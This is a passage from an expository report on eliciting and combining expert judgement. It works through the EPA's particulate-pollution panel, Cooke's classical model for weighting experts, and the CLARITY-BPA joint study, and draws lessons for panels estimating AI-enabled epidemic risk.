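The earthquake committee never tested how accurate its experts were. In the mid-2000s, an American team and a European team questioned experts about deaths from another disputed hazard, fine particles in the air. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come from sources such as engines, power stations and fires. The American team published its experts' answers side by side. The European team scored its experts on questions with known answers and tried giving more weight to the more accurate experts.

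### Twelve American experts

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to estimate the monetary value of its air rules, and most of that value comes from avoided deaths. Avoided deaths made up 85–95% of the benefits in the agency's main analyses of the Clean Air Act and its diesel engine rules, according to *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006), a report by Industrial Economics, the consulting firm that questioned the experts. A later journal article on the study, *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*, puts the share at up to 90%. In 2002 the National Research Council advised the EPA to obtain probability distributions for its main uncertainties, and to ask experts where data were scarce or conflicting.

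The experts had plenty of data in this case. Researchers had followed large groups of adults for years and compared death rates in cities with cleaner and dirtier air. These studies left doubt about whether the particles caused the difference, how large the effect was, and how well the results applied to the whole country.

To keep its own preferences out of the choice of panel, Industrial Economics searched the literature for the 32 most-published authors on particles and health and asked each to nominate ten people. It split the 32 at random into four groups and asked each group for a different kind of expert, such as experts on long-term exposure or on biological mechanisms. Twenty-five replied, and the firm invited each group's two most-nominated people and one more. Most of these nine were epidemiologists, so the EPA got further names from the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation,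 and three more experts joined. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine.

An outsider could repeat this procedure, but it favours well-published insiders. Eight of the twelve panel members were among the original 32 nominators, although nobody could nominate themselves. Two members, Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, were partly judging their own work, because they were lead authors on two of the most influential studies of particle pollution and deaths.

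Between January and April 2006, two interviewers spent about eight hours with each expert. The main question was by what percentage yearly deaths among American adults would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. The first half of the day was mostly about the evidence. The interviewers asked for specific studies and then for evidence on the other side, and the experts wrote possible sources of error on cards and ranked them. The experts gave numbers only after this. The interviewers preferred to start with the ends of the range, because people who start from a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. During the interview, software plotted each distribution and converted it into a number of deaths, which gave the experts a kind of feedback that Livermore's earthquake experts had largely lacked.

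The American Cancer Society's study, one of the two that the experts relied on most, probably underestimated the harm from particles nationally. Only 11% of its participants had not finished high school, compared with about 30% of American adults, and particles appeared to harm people without a high school education most. Pope had reweighted the study's results to correct for this and found an effect 30–50% larger. Six of the twelve experts allowed for the problem in their own estimates, either by raising the study's figure or by relying more on a study of six cities whose participants were closer to the national average.

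### How doubt about causation entered

The interviewers asked separately how likely it was that fine particles cause deaths at all. Ten experts said 90% or more, one said 70% and one said 35%. Each expert could then include this doubt in their distribution for the effect or give a conditional distribution, which assumed the effect was real. Five included the doubt, and the other seven, including the two most doubtful, gave conditional distributions.

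Including doubt about causation greatly changes a sceptic's estimate. Suppose an expert sees a 35% chance that particles cause deaths and expects an average effect of 1% if they do. Including the doubt leaves a 65% chance of no effect, which cuts the average to 0.35% and the median to zero. For an expert who sees a 70% chance of causation, the new median is about the 29th percentile of the distribution that assumes causation. A panel on AI and epidemics would face the same choice about whether to include doubt if an expert thought language models probably give attackers no useful help but could help a great deal if they help at all.

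The medians ran from 0.7% to 1.6% both among the experts who gave conditional distributions and among those who had included their doubt. The highest median was about 2.3 times the lowest, whereas estimates in the dispute about AI differ by factors of ten or more. Nearly all the experts gave wider ranges than the statistical margins in the main studies, which Industrial Economics took as a sign that they had considered more sources of error. But all twelve drew on the same few studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent experts would be.

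Industrial Economics published the twelve distributions separately. Reviewers of an earlier pilot study had objected to its combined figure, partly because an average may be a result that no expert on the panel accepts. Separate distributions preserved the disagreement, but the EPA still had to work out what each one implied for a proposed rule. When the firm pooled the answers as a check, no single expert changed the result by more than 8%, so a combined figure would have done little harm here.

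The pilot study also shows how much such results can vary between panels. In 2003 and 2004, its five experts gave medians from zero to 0.7%, and the highest of these equalled the lowest median on the second panel. Three of the five put the chance of causation at only 40–50%. Industrial Economics attributed the second panel's higher estimates mainly to new research, such as an analysis of Los Angeles that found effects two to three times as large as the cancer society's original ones. It said the different mix of experts may also have contributed. Because the research and the experts had both changed, nobody could say how much each contributed to the increase.

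### Six European experts and a test

Tuomisto, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *Uncertainty in mortality response to airborne fine particulate matter*, put the same problem to six European air pollution experts and also tested them with 12 seed questions. The true answers were unknown at the time of the interviews but available when the team did the analysis. Like the Americans, the six disagreed about the effect of particles, and their test results differed significantly. The team combined their judgements in two ways, with equal weights and with weights based on the test results. The equally weighted combination performed acceptably on the 12 questions, and the performance-weighted one did better.

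The European team could thus offer one distribution and a reason to trust it, while the EPA had twelve distributions and no measure of which experts' ranges were most reliable. The strength of the European team's reason depends on the scoring method.

### The classical model

The method is called Cooke's classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. The hypothesis is that an expert's stated probabilities are accurate, and the score measures how well the answers to the seed questions support it. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the formulas.

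For each seed question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) includes an example from an American study of food-borne illness. Given that laboratories had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, experts had to estimate how many contained *Salmonella*. The answer was 200.

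The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value. Let *p* stand for these expected shares, *s* for the shares the expert actually gets, and *N* for the number of seed questions. The analyst calculates

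2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

where Σ means adding up the four intervals and an empty interval counts as zero. The result is zero if the observed and expected shares are identical, and it grows as they move apart. For an accurate expert and a large *N*, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging mismatches of this kind. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that an accurate expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. A score near zero means that the stated probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

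The table works through two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share, *p* | Expert A: answers | Expert A: *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | Expert B: answers | Expert B: *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 5% | 1 | 0.0693 | 4 | 0.8318 |
| Low value to median | 45% | 4 | −0.0471 | 2 | −0.1622 |
| Median to high value | 45% | 4 | −0.0471 | 1 | −0.1504 |
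| Above the high value | 5% | 1 | 0.0693 | 3 | 0.5375 |
| Total | 100% | 10 | 0.0444 | 10 | 1.0567 |

Multiplying the totals by 2 × 10 gives 0.89 for Expert A and 21.13 for Expert B. On the chi-square curve, these correspond to scores of about 0.83 and 0.0001. Expert A's ranges contained eight of the ten answers. That is the best result possible with ten questions, because a perfect score of 1 would require half an answer to fall in an interval, so it takes at least 20 questions. Expert B's ranges contained only three answers, and an accurate expert would do that badly or worse about once in 10,000 tests.

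Experts score well by giving ranges of the right width, and a good best estimate can leave the score unchanged or even lower it. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who scores 0.83 on ten questions. Changing four of the expert's medians to match the true answers exactly lowers the score to 0.39, because an answer equal to the median counts as lying below it. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into the difference between two scores that are both above about 0.05. They also show by simulation that the chi-square curve fits poorly with only ten questions.

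An expert could achieve good statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also includes an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is again 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, and *r* is the share of the whole range that each of the expert's intervals takes up. When answers span several powers of ten, the analyst measures these shares on a logarithmic scale. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the range scores zero. On a range from 0 to 100, the values 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and halving the width to 40, 50 and 60 roughly doubles the score to 1.15. The analyst then averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

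An expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information if the accuracy reaches a chosen cut-off, and zero otherwise. Suppose Expert A gave fairly wide ranges, with an information score of 0.55, and Expert B gave narrow ones, with a score of 1.15. Multiplying these by the experts' accuracy scores gives 0.46 and 0.0001, so Expert A gets about 4,000 times as much weight as Expert B. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that he designed the product so that accuracy would dominate. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy varies by several powers of ten.

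The cut-off ensures that experts maximise their expected score over a long run of questions only by stating what they believe, which meets Cooke's condition that incentives be neutral. The theory does not determine where to put the cut-off, so an analyst can set it at 0.05 or 0.01, or low enough to include everyone. In the optimised version, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off in turn, combines the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of accuracy and information.

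The model averages the experts' probabilities, not their low, middle and high values. This matters especially when a panel is divided. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps a cluster around each expert's range. In the *Salmonella* example, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted combined distributions were both quite close to the true answer of 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the medians had errors about 1.5 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted ones. Even an organiser who wants a single number should therefore ask experts for ranges.

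### When one or two people hold all the weight

Cooke notes that optimising the cut-off typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. This makes little difference to the answer when the panel broadly agrees, but on a divided panel it can determine which side's view the answer reflects.

The invented panel of six sceptics (0.01% a year) and five worried experts (2%) had a mean estimate of 0.91%. Suppose that each estimate is the mean of that expert's distribution, and that only two experts pass the cut-off, one from each camp, with accuracy scores of 0.83 and 0.39 and the same information score. The combined estimate is 0.65% if the sceptic has the higher accuracy score and 1.36% if the worried expert does. If the optimised cut-off also excludes the lower scorer, the estimate becomes either 0.01% or 2%. Hanea and Nane consider these same two scores too close to rank one expert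 above another, yet here the difference between them could determine whether a government restricts a model.

In response to the complaint that the model discards experts, Cooke says that an expert with zero weight still helps to set the range for each question, and that the study still records the expert's reasons. He also argues that a smaller group of experts already captures what those with zero weight would have contributed. That may be true of the seed questions, where the analyst can check it, but it does not follow that it is true of the question in dispute. Two virologists might give nearly identical answers about infection rates but differ by a factor of 200 about AI, and an optimisation that treated one of them as redundant would remove a whole camp's view from the result.

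Many studies also use item weights, in which an expert's weight on each question depends partly on their information score for that question. Experts can then reduce their influence on topics they know little about by giving wide ranges. But an expert who gives a narrow range on the disputed question gains influence on it, even though no one can check whether the confidence is justified. This favours the more certain camp, but the effect is modest because information scores vary so little.

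A stronger defence is that the experts accept the method before anyone knows the weights. If both camps agreed to the test, a sceptic who loses all influence because of it has less reason to complain than one whom a facilitator gave less weight for holding an unusual view. Whether the camps should agree to the test depends on how well performance weighting has worked.

### The record since 2006

Experts are often poor judges of their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found fewer than a third of the experts statistically accurate. The studies covered subjects such as ice sheets, volcanic eruptions and invasive carp, so the problem is not limited to one profession. A panel that weights everyone equally will usually include many people whose 90% ranges miss far more than 10% of the answers. Averaging offsets much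 of this overconfidence, because combining narrow ranges that are centered on different values produces a wide one.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke compared the two kinds of weighting on the same 33 studies. When they scored each combination on the seed questions that had produced the weights, performance weighting had the higher product of accuracy and information in all but one study. On average, its product was 3.4 times that of equal weighting. Adopting the best expert's answers also beat equal weighting, by a factor of 1.8. In a dozen studies, the performance-weighted combination was identical to the best expert.

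This comparison is called in-sample, and it favors the method because it uses the same questions to weight the experts and to test the result. A fairer test would use the questions that the studies set out to answer, but those answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore held back some of the seed questions. In a study with ten, they calculated the weights from eight, scored the combination on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

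Performance weighting still scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. But its average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to about 1.4, and all of the remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. Its information score was about twice that of equal weighting, while its statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke call this loss of accuracy the out-of-sample penalty.

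A later analysis by Cooke and colleagues covered 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of them, although its average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy small, because a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. But in a typical study these scores come from only two or three withheld questions, too few to expose much overconfidence. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) simulated tests with five questions, and an assessor whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 80% of the time still averaged 0.41. An average of 0.43 is therefore compatible with ranges that are noticeably too narrow.

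Whether performance weighting scores better also depends on multiplying accuracy by information, which rewards narrower ranges. An engineer sizing a flood barrier may accept a slightly less reliable range that is half as wide. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophic epidemic has more reason to worry about what lies outside the range, and might prefer the wider one.

The results do offer some reassurance about giving all the weight to one expert. Performance weighting's advantage over equal weighting was a factor of 2.0 in studies where it had chosen a single expert and 1.4 in the others. The advantage was also larger when the best expert was very accurate. The method seems to work by finding a good expert, and it helps little when the panel doesn't have one.

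### Critics and replies

In 2008, Robert Clemen tested how well performance weighting works out of sample. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the new combination predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, a result that luck could easily explain. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant advantage across 40.

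Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives each of them half the weight and a combined forecast of 50%, which is sensible. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68%. The test then scores this forecast on the missing tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse. Over all ten tosses, the method looks about 90 times worse than it is.

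The bias is real and weakens Clemen's result. But Cooke's own example from real data also shows that the weights can change greatly when the seed questions change. In a study of how pollutants disperse in the atmosphere, the analysts had 23 seed questions, and two of the eight experts received all the weight, at 77% and 23%. Removing a single question could raise the leading expert's weight to 100% or lower it to 41%. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. An organiser with a divided panel needs confidence in the particular weights, but Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general and cannot validate the weights in any one study.

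More seed questions would help distinguish accurate experts from inaccurate ones. In Cooke's simulations, an expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time had a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 on ten questions, and so would pass almost half the time. That expert also had a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly accurate colleague. Earlier guidance suggested eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. However, long tests tire experts, and good questions take time to find.

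Other researchers suspected that the differences between experts were mostly noise, caused by tiredness, distraction or an unlucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly redistributing the panel's answers to each question among its members, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's good and bad answers. They made 1,000 shuffled panels for each of the 49 studies. If noise explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimated that noise might still be a sufficient explanation in about a fifth of the studies. When Cooke extended the test to 58 studies in 2022, the share was between a fifth and a quarter.

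This is the best evidence that some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty, and it does not depend on splitting a short list of questions in two. However, the method's inventor co-wrote most of the validation work. Colson and Cooke report that other researchers' software often disagreed with the standard program for the model, and that only one independently written program matched it after corrections. That is a fair criticism of some of the unfavourable results, but it also means that few outsiders have successfully checked the favourable ones.

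Cooke also disputes the common practice in forecasting tournaments of scoring each prediction separately and adding up the results. In his example, two forecasters each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, and both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, rain falls on 5% of the 5% days, 15% of the 15% days, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster gets the better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665, although the stated probabilities are badly wrong. Cooke warns against relying on that forecaster. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would still do better with the second forecaster, who is never on the wrong side of 50%. But a decision that depends on the probability itself, such as whether a risk exceeds 0.5% a year, needs stated probabilities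 that match how often events happen, as the first forecaster's do.

### Whether seed questions predict accuracy on the target

All these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions. The classical model also assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the target question, the one the study is meant to answer. Hanea and Nane call this one of the model's main assumptions. It has had little direct testing because the answers to target questions have later become known in only a few studies.

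The assumption is most plausible when the seed questions resemble the target questions. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for predictions in the same field, with answers due soon after the interviews. If the target is the share of unvaccinated European children in 2030, a good seed question might ask for a recent figure from an official report due next month. Their last resort is a question about past results in a neighbouring field. They describe a study of a parasite that had only recently begun to infect a species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how well experts carry their knowledge over to neighbouring fields.

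Experts who are good at one kind of judgement may not be good at another, even in the same field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who gave better ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together. Livermore's earthquake estimates went wrong over how quantities vary together, so seed questions about single quantities might have given the most weight to the wrong experts.

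The classical model is hard to apply to the yearly chance of an epidemic because it is built for quantities on a continuous scale. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it has seen little use and needs many more seed questions. An organiser could instead ask experts for ranges for the number of attempts per decade or the share of them that would succeed. Good ranges for quantities such as *Salmonella* counts would show that an expert knows the limits of their own knowledge, which is useful, but not that the expert can tell a 0.01% chance from a 2% chance.

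The choice of seed questions could also favour one camp. Questions about virology might give most of the weight to virologists, and questions about the progress of language models might give it to AI researchers. Hanea and Nane suggest balancing the questions between disciplines or using separate panels. The model's emphasis on accuracy reduces the problem somewhat, because a virologist who gives honestly wide ranges for questions about AI can still score well, though those ranges are less informative. Trials of people working with AI could supply seed questions close to the dispute. But nobody has true answers to questions about how many people would try to start an epidemic, so an organiser would have to weight experts on that part of the estimate by their accuracy on other subjects.

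## Bisphenol A: a joint study by opposed camps

Weighting experts by accuracy accepts their disagreement as it stands. Scientists who disagreed about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, tried to resolve their dispute by running an experiment together. BPA weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen, and an American survey in 2003–04 found it in the urine of 93% of people aged six or over. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and most other regulators judged it safe in the amounts people normally consume. These regulators relied on guideline studies, which use large groups of animals and an internationally accepted list of tests, such as weighing organs and examining tissue under a microscope.

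Many university scientists had meanwhile reported harm in animals at low doses. Their studies were smaller and often measured things that the guidelines leave out, such as gene activity, brain structure and behaviour. *Advancing human health risk assessment* describes a few guideline studies on one side and hundreds of small ones on the other. Regulators gave the small studies less weight because many used new, unvalidated measures, while academics suspected that the standard tests missed the effects of hormone-like chemicals. Some of the concern came from within government. In 2008 the National Toxicology Program, a federal body, expressed "some concern" about effects on the brain, behaviour and prostate in fetuses, infants and children, and the FDA agreed in 2010.

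### One set of rats for both camps

Planning for the joint programme, CLARITY-BPA, began in 2010. Its partners were the FDA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), which funds university research. Schug, Heindel and colleagues described the plan in *A new approach to synergize academic and guideline-compliant research* (2013). An FDA laboratory would run a two-year guideline study, called the core study, and university laboratories would examine littermates of its rats. NIEHS chose the university projects, and FDA scientists checked only their feasibility. The projects covered effects that academics had already linked to BPA, so the programme could test whether those effects would recur under controlled conditions. Fourteen university researchers eventually took part.

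Staff at the FDA laboratory gave pregnant rats BPA by mouth from the sixth day of pregnancy, and dosed the pups directly from the day after birth. They used five daily doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, each ten times the one before. Even the lowest was at least five times what nearly all people consume. Some rats received BPA only until weaning at 21 days, to reveal any lasting effects of early exposure, and others received it all their lives. The two-year study had 46 to 50 rats of each sex for every dose and schedule. Two further groups received ethinyl oestradiol, a synthetic oestrogen, at doses the university researchers chose, to check that the animals would respond to a known hormone.

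*NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) describes strict blinding. With few exceptions, the university laboratories received coded samples without knowing which animals had been given BPA. Each laboratory had to deposit its raw data in a government database before learning the codes. If several laboratories shared a set of animals, all had to submit their data before any could see the codes. This stopped anyone from adjusting measurements to fit a theory or quietly dropping an unwelcome result.

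Every university project had a seat on a steering committee that set policy and resolved conflicts. The partners signed articles of collaboration and a publications agreement, which covered sample collection, data sharing, authorship and the review of manuscripts.

Contamination could have obscured the lowest-dose results. At one researcher's request, the laboratory gave a few extra rats a dose of 250,000 micrograms of BPA, and some of the other animals shared rooms with them. Eight of ten control females tested from those rooms had traces of BPA in their blood, while almost all the controls housed away from the extra rats had none. The organisers recorded which animals had shared a room and when, so analysts could check whether the contamination had affected the results.

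### What the rats showed

The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the CLARITY-BPA Core Study* (2018) found that the statistical differences at doses below 25,000 micrograms formed no clear pattern across doses, organs or ages. A few changes at 25,000 micrograms, in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland, might have been due to BPA. The higher dose of synthetic oestrogen had obvious effects. Females on that dose had a higher rate of mammary cancer, and more than 90% of them had abnormally long fertile phases at 16 weeks.

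The most disputed result was also about mammary cancer. Among females that received the lowest dose of BPA until weaning, 22% developed adenocarcinoma, a malignant tumour, compared with 6% of controls (p = 0.016), or about 11 rats in 50 compared with 3 in 50. The core study questioned whether BPA was the cause, because neither higher doses nor lifelong dosing increased the cancer, and the rats dosed until weaning showed no other mammary changes that would support the finding.

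The number of comparisons supports their doubt. Five doses and two schedules gave ten BPA groups to compare with controls for this tumour alone. If BPA had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.016 is 1 − 0.984¹⁰, or about 15%. But the lifelong group on the lowest dose also had more small patches of abnormal mammary cells than controls, in 14% of rats against none at one year and 15% against 4% at two years. This increase was significant only in a secondary statistical test, so it is weak evidence, but it points in the same direction as the tumour result.

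The university laboratories reported more effects, many of them at the lowest dose. The core study had seen no changes in brain tissue, but university researchers found some structural changes, altered activity of hormone-related genes, and limited effects on learning and memory that differed by sex. Low doses, but not higher ones, changed mammary gland development in ways that might raise cancer risk. BPA alone did not cause prostate cancer, but when researchers also gave rats oestrogen later in life to imitate the hormones of ageing men, BPA increased prostate cancer, most strongly at 2.5 micrograms. However, the immune study found no significant change in the make-up of the rats' immune cells, according to *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A*.

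### Two readings of the same data

Soon after the draft core report appeared in February 2018, and before outside scientists had reviewed it, the FDA said it "continues to conclude that BPA is safe for the currently authorized uses" (Food Packaging Forum, *Scientists concerned about FDA's conclusions on BPA safety*, 2018). The draft contained none of the university results. When the final version came out that September, the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, said the report strongly supported BPA's safety.

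Jerrold Heindel, who had helped manage the university grants at NIEHS, objected to treating the core study's findings as the programme's conclusion. In a commentary for Environmental Health News, *The CLARITY Study*, Heindel wrote that the design required a single integrated report, approved by every participant, and that without one the scientists were back in "the same polarizing situation" the programme was supposed to end. In 2020 Heindel and co-authors published their own synthesis, *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies*. They concluded that BPA can harm the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart. Their main argument was that different laboratories, working blind, had found effects of the lowest dose in several organs of the same animals.

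That argument has some merit, because chance errors in separate laboratories should not cluster in the same group of rats. But rats in one group can share a chance difference unrelated to BPA, which several laboratories would then detect. The synthesis also covered only eight of the university studies.

Toxicologists on the other side emphasised the synthetic oestrogen. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* (2021) points out that the oestrogen clearly affected oestrogen-sensitive measures in the core study, while low doses of BPA had no consistent effects. If the rats could respond to an oestrogen but didn't respond to BPA, the simplest explanation is that low doses of BPA are too weak to matter. This argument is persuasive for effects that work through oestrogen and that the core study measured, but it doesn't address effects on measures that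 only the universities used.

John Bucher, a senior National Toxicology Program scientist who helped start the project, drew a third conclusion, which NIEHS (2021) reported after Bucher's retirement. Because the core study was essentially negative at low doses and many university papers reported harm, Bucher suggested that guideline studies may not detect every hazard. An FDA toxicologist could accept both premises but conclude that the university measures detect harmless changes.

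### What the partners had not settled

The partners had not agreed which outcomes count as harm. A tumour clearly does. A change in the activity of a hormone receptor gene might be an early step towards disease or a normal adjustment with no consequences. The prostate result is a harder case, since the cancer increased only in rats that had also received extra hormones. A regulator might call those conditions artificial, while an academic might call them a fair model of an older man.

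They also disagreed about effects that do not grow steadily with dose. Toxicologists usually expect a larger dose to do more damage, so they see an effect that appears at 2.5 micrograms and vanishes at 25 as a sign of chance. Scientists who study hormones argue that hormone-like chemicals can have non-monotonic effects, meaning they can act differently at low and high doses. These scientists therefore do not dismiss the tumours just because the effect was missing at higher doses.

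People with these different expectations can look at identical data, reason correctly and still disagree. Suppose a result like the mammary cancer finding is ten times as likely if BPA has a real low-dose effect as if it has none. A scientist who thought such an effect 50% likely beforehand should now think it about 91% likely, while one who thought it 1% likely should now think it about 9% likely.

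The partners had also not settled how to combine the two sets of results. Under an early NIEHS plan, all the results would go into the final report. In 2018 the National Toxicology Program's *Report on the Peer Review of the Draft NTP Research Report* still gave the following year as the expected date for integrated conclusions. The National Toxicology Program's *Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on Bisphenol A Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA)* (2021), published that October, summarises the core study and 19 university papers, organ by organ. It offers no interpretation, and its disclaimer states that contributors did not necessarily accept one another's findings. The draft was titled "Final Report", but the published version is titled "A Compendium of Published Findings". NIEHS acknowledged that the authors had aimed for a synthesis but failed to reach a consensus.

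The CLARITY-BPA programme still improved the debate. It made all the data public, and the camps could no longer blame their conflicting results on differences in rats, diet, dosing or housing. They had to argue instead about which measurements mattered and how to interpret them.

### Europe's new limit

The argument moved to Europe, where the European Commission had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to include the CLARITY-BPA results in its new assessment of BPA, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*. In 2023 EFSA cut the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. Someone who consumes 0.5 micrograms per kilogram a day, near the top of the usual range, went from an eighth of the limit to 2,500 times the limit with no change in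 diet.

EFSA based the figure mainly on a study in mice, in which BPA increased the number of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. The European Medicines Agency disagreed, arguing in part that BPA had not affected these cells in CLARITY-BPA. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), a commentary that supports EFSA, replies that the programme never measured them. The programme's plan supports this reply, since the immune tests that Heindel and colleagues list cover broad classes of cell and include nothing specific to Th17. The commentary also cites CLARITY-BPA in EFSA's favour, arguing that effects at the lowest dose in several organs fully justify the limit. That goes too far, because the lowest dose was 12,500 times the new limit and cannot show what happens near it.

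Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment also rejected EFSA's figure and proposed 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher. In December 2024, the European Commission nevertheless adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia continue to regard ordinary dietary exposure as safe, according to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025). Scientists were still working out the NOAEL, the highest dose at which a study finds no harm, seven years after the core study's results came out.

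### An agreed design without an agreed rule

The organisers called CLARITY-BPA a consortium and a "cooperative agreement", not an adversarial collaboration. It meets part of the definition, because people who disagreed designed an experiment together, accepted blinding, and gave up control over when they would see the results. But an adversarial collaboration also needs tests that could show who is right. The published plans do not specify a result that would count for or against either camp, and participants did not have to commit in advance to changing their minds.

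A rule for interpreting the results could have been fairly short. Before seeing the codes, the partners could have named a few main outcomes, stated how large a change would count as harm, and decided whether an effect at a single dose would count if it appeared on only one dosing schedule. The mammary cancer result would then have counted as harm or not under a standard that both camps had accepted.

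They might not have agreed on such a rule, since how to treat single-dose effects was one of the main points in dispute. In that case they could have agreed to repeat any surprising result in new animals, with one dose and one outcome fixed beforehand. By the standard approximation, a repeat with about 100 rats on the lowest dose and 100 controls would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a true difference between 22% and 6%. First findings often exaggerate an effect, so a careful team would use more rats. A clear result would have been hard to explain away, whether for academics if the effect failed to appear or for regulators if it did.

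A joint trial of AI and biological risk could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that novices with a language model complete more of the early laboratory steps than novices with only the internet, but no more of them finish the whole task. People who worry about AI would see this as evidence of uplift, and sceptics would see it as evidence that practical skill is still a barrier. Blinding the graders and sharing the data would not settle this disagreement, so the two camps would need to decide beforehand whether partial progress counts, how large a difference matters, and how far each possible result should move their estimates of the yearly risk. If each side also made forecasts before the results came out, readers could at least see which results surprised which side.

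## Bioweapons and pandemic panels before language models

Experts on deliberate epidemics have very few cases to study, whereas both camps in the BPA dispute could examine the same rats. These experts disagreed about the danger long before anyone asked them about language models. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought they could get a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, a paper on reducing that threat, says the commission arguably never substantiated the forecast.

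The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, replied in 2010 that the commission had exaggerated. It said official exercises often relied on unrealistic assumptions about disease and ignored how hard it would be for terrorists to organise and carry out an attack. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticised policymakers in 2014 for treating attacks as imminent without much analysis of who the attackers might be. Sceptics make much the same arguments about AI today.

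### Two rounds with 59 experts

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, is a common way to question a panel of experts. An organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, and each answers alone. The organiser returns a summary of all the answers, usually with the reasons people gave but without their names. The experts may revise their answers in a second round, and the organiser can repeat the process until the answers stop changing. Because nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, who can back down without embarrassment.

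Answers often move closer together over the rounds, but this can happen without anyone being persuaded. Some people drift towards the median because they don't want to be the odd one out, and others leave. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 Delphi study of biosecurity experts in German-speaking countries, planned for high dropout and considered 8 to 20 people a suitable panel size. If the most and least worried members of a panel of ten leave after the first round, the range of answers narrows even if nobody changes their mind.

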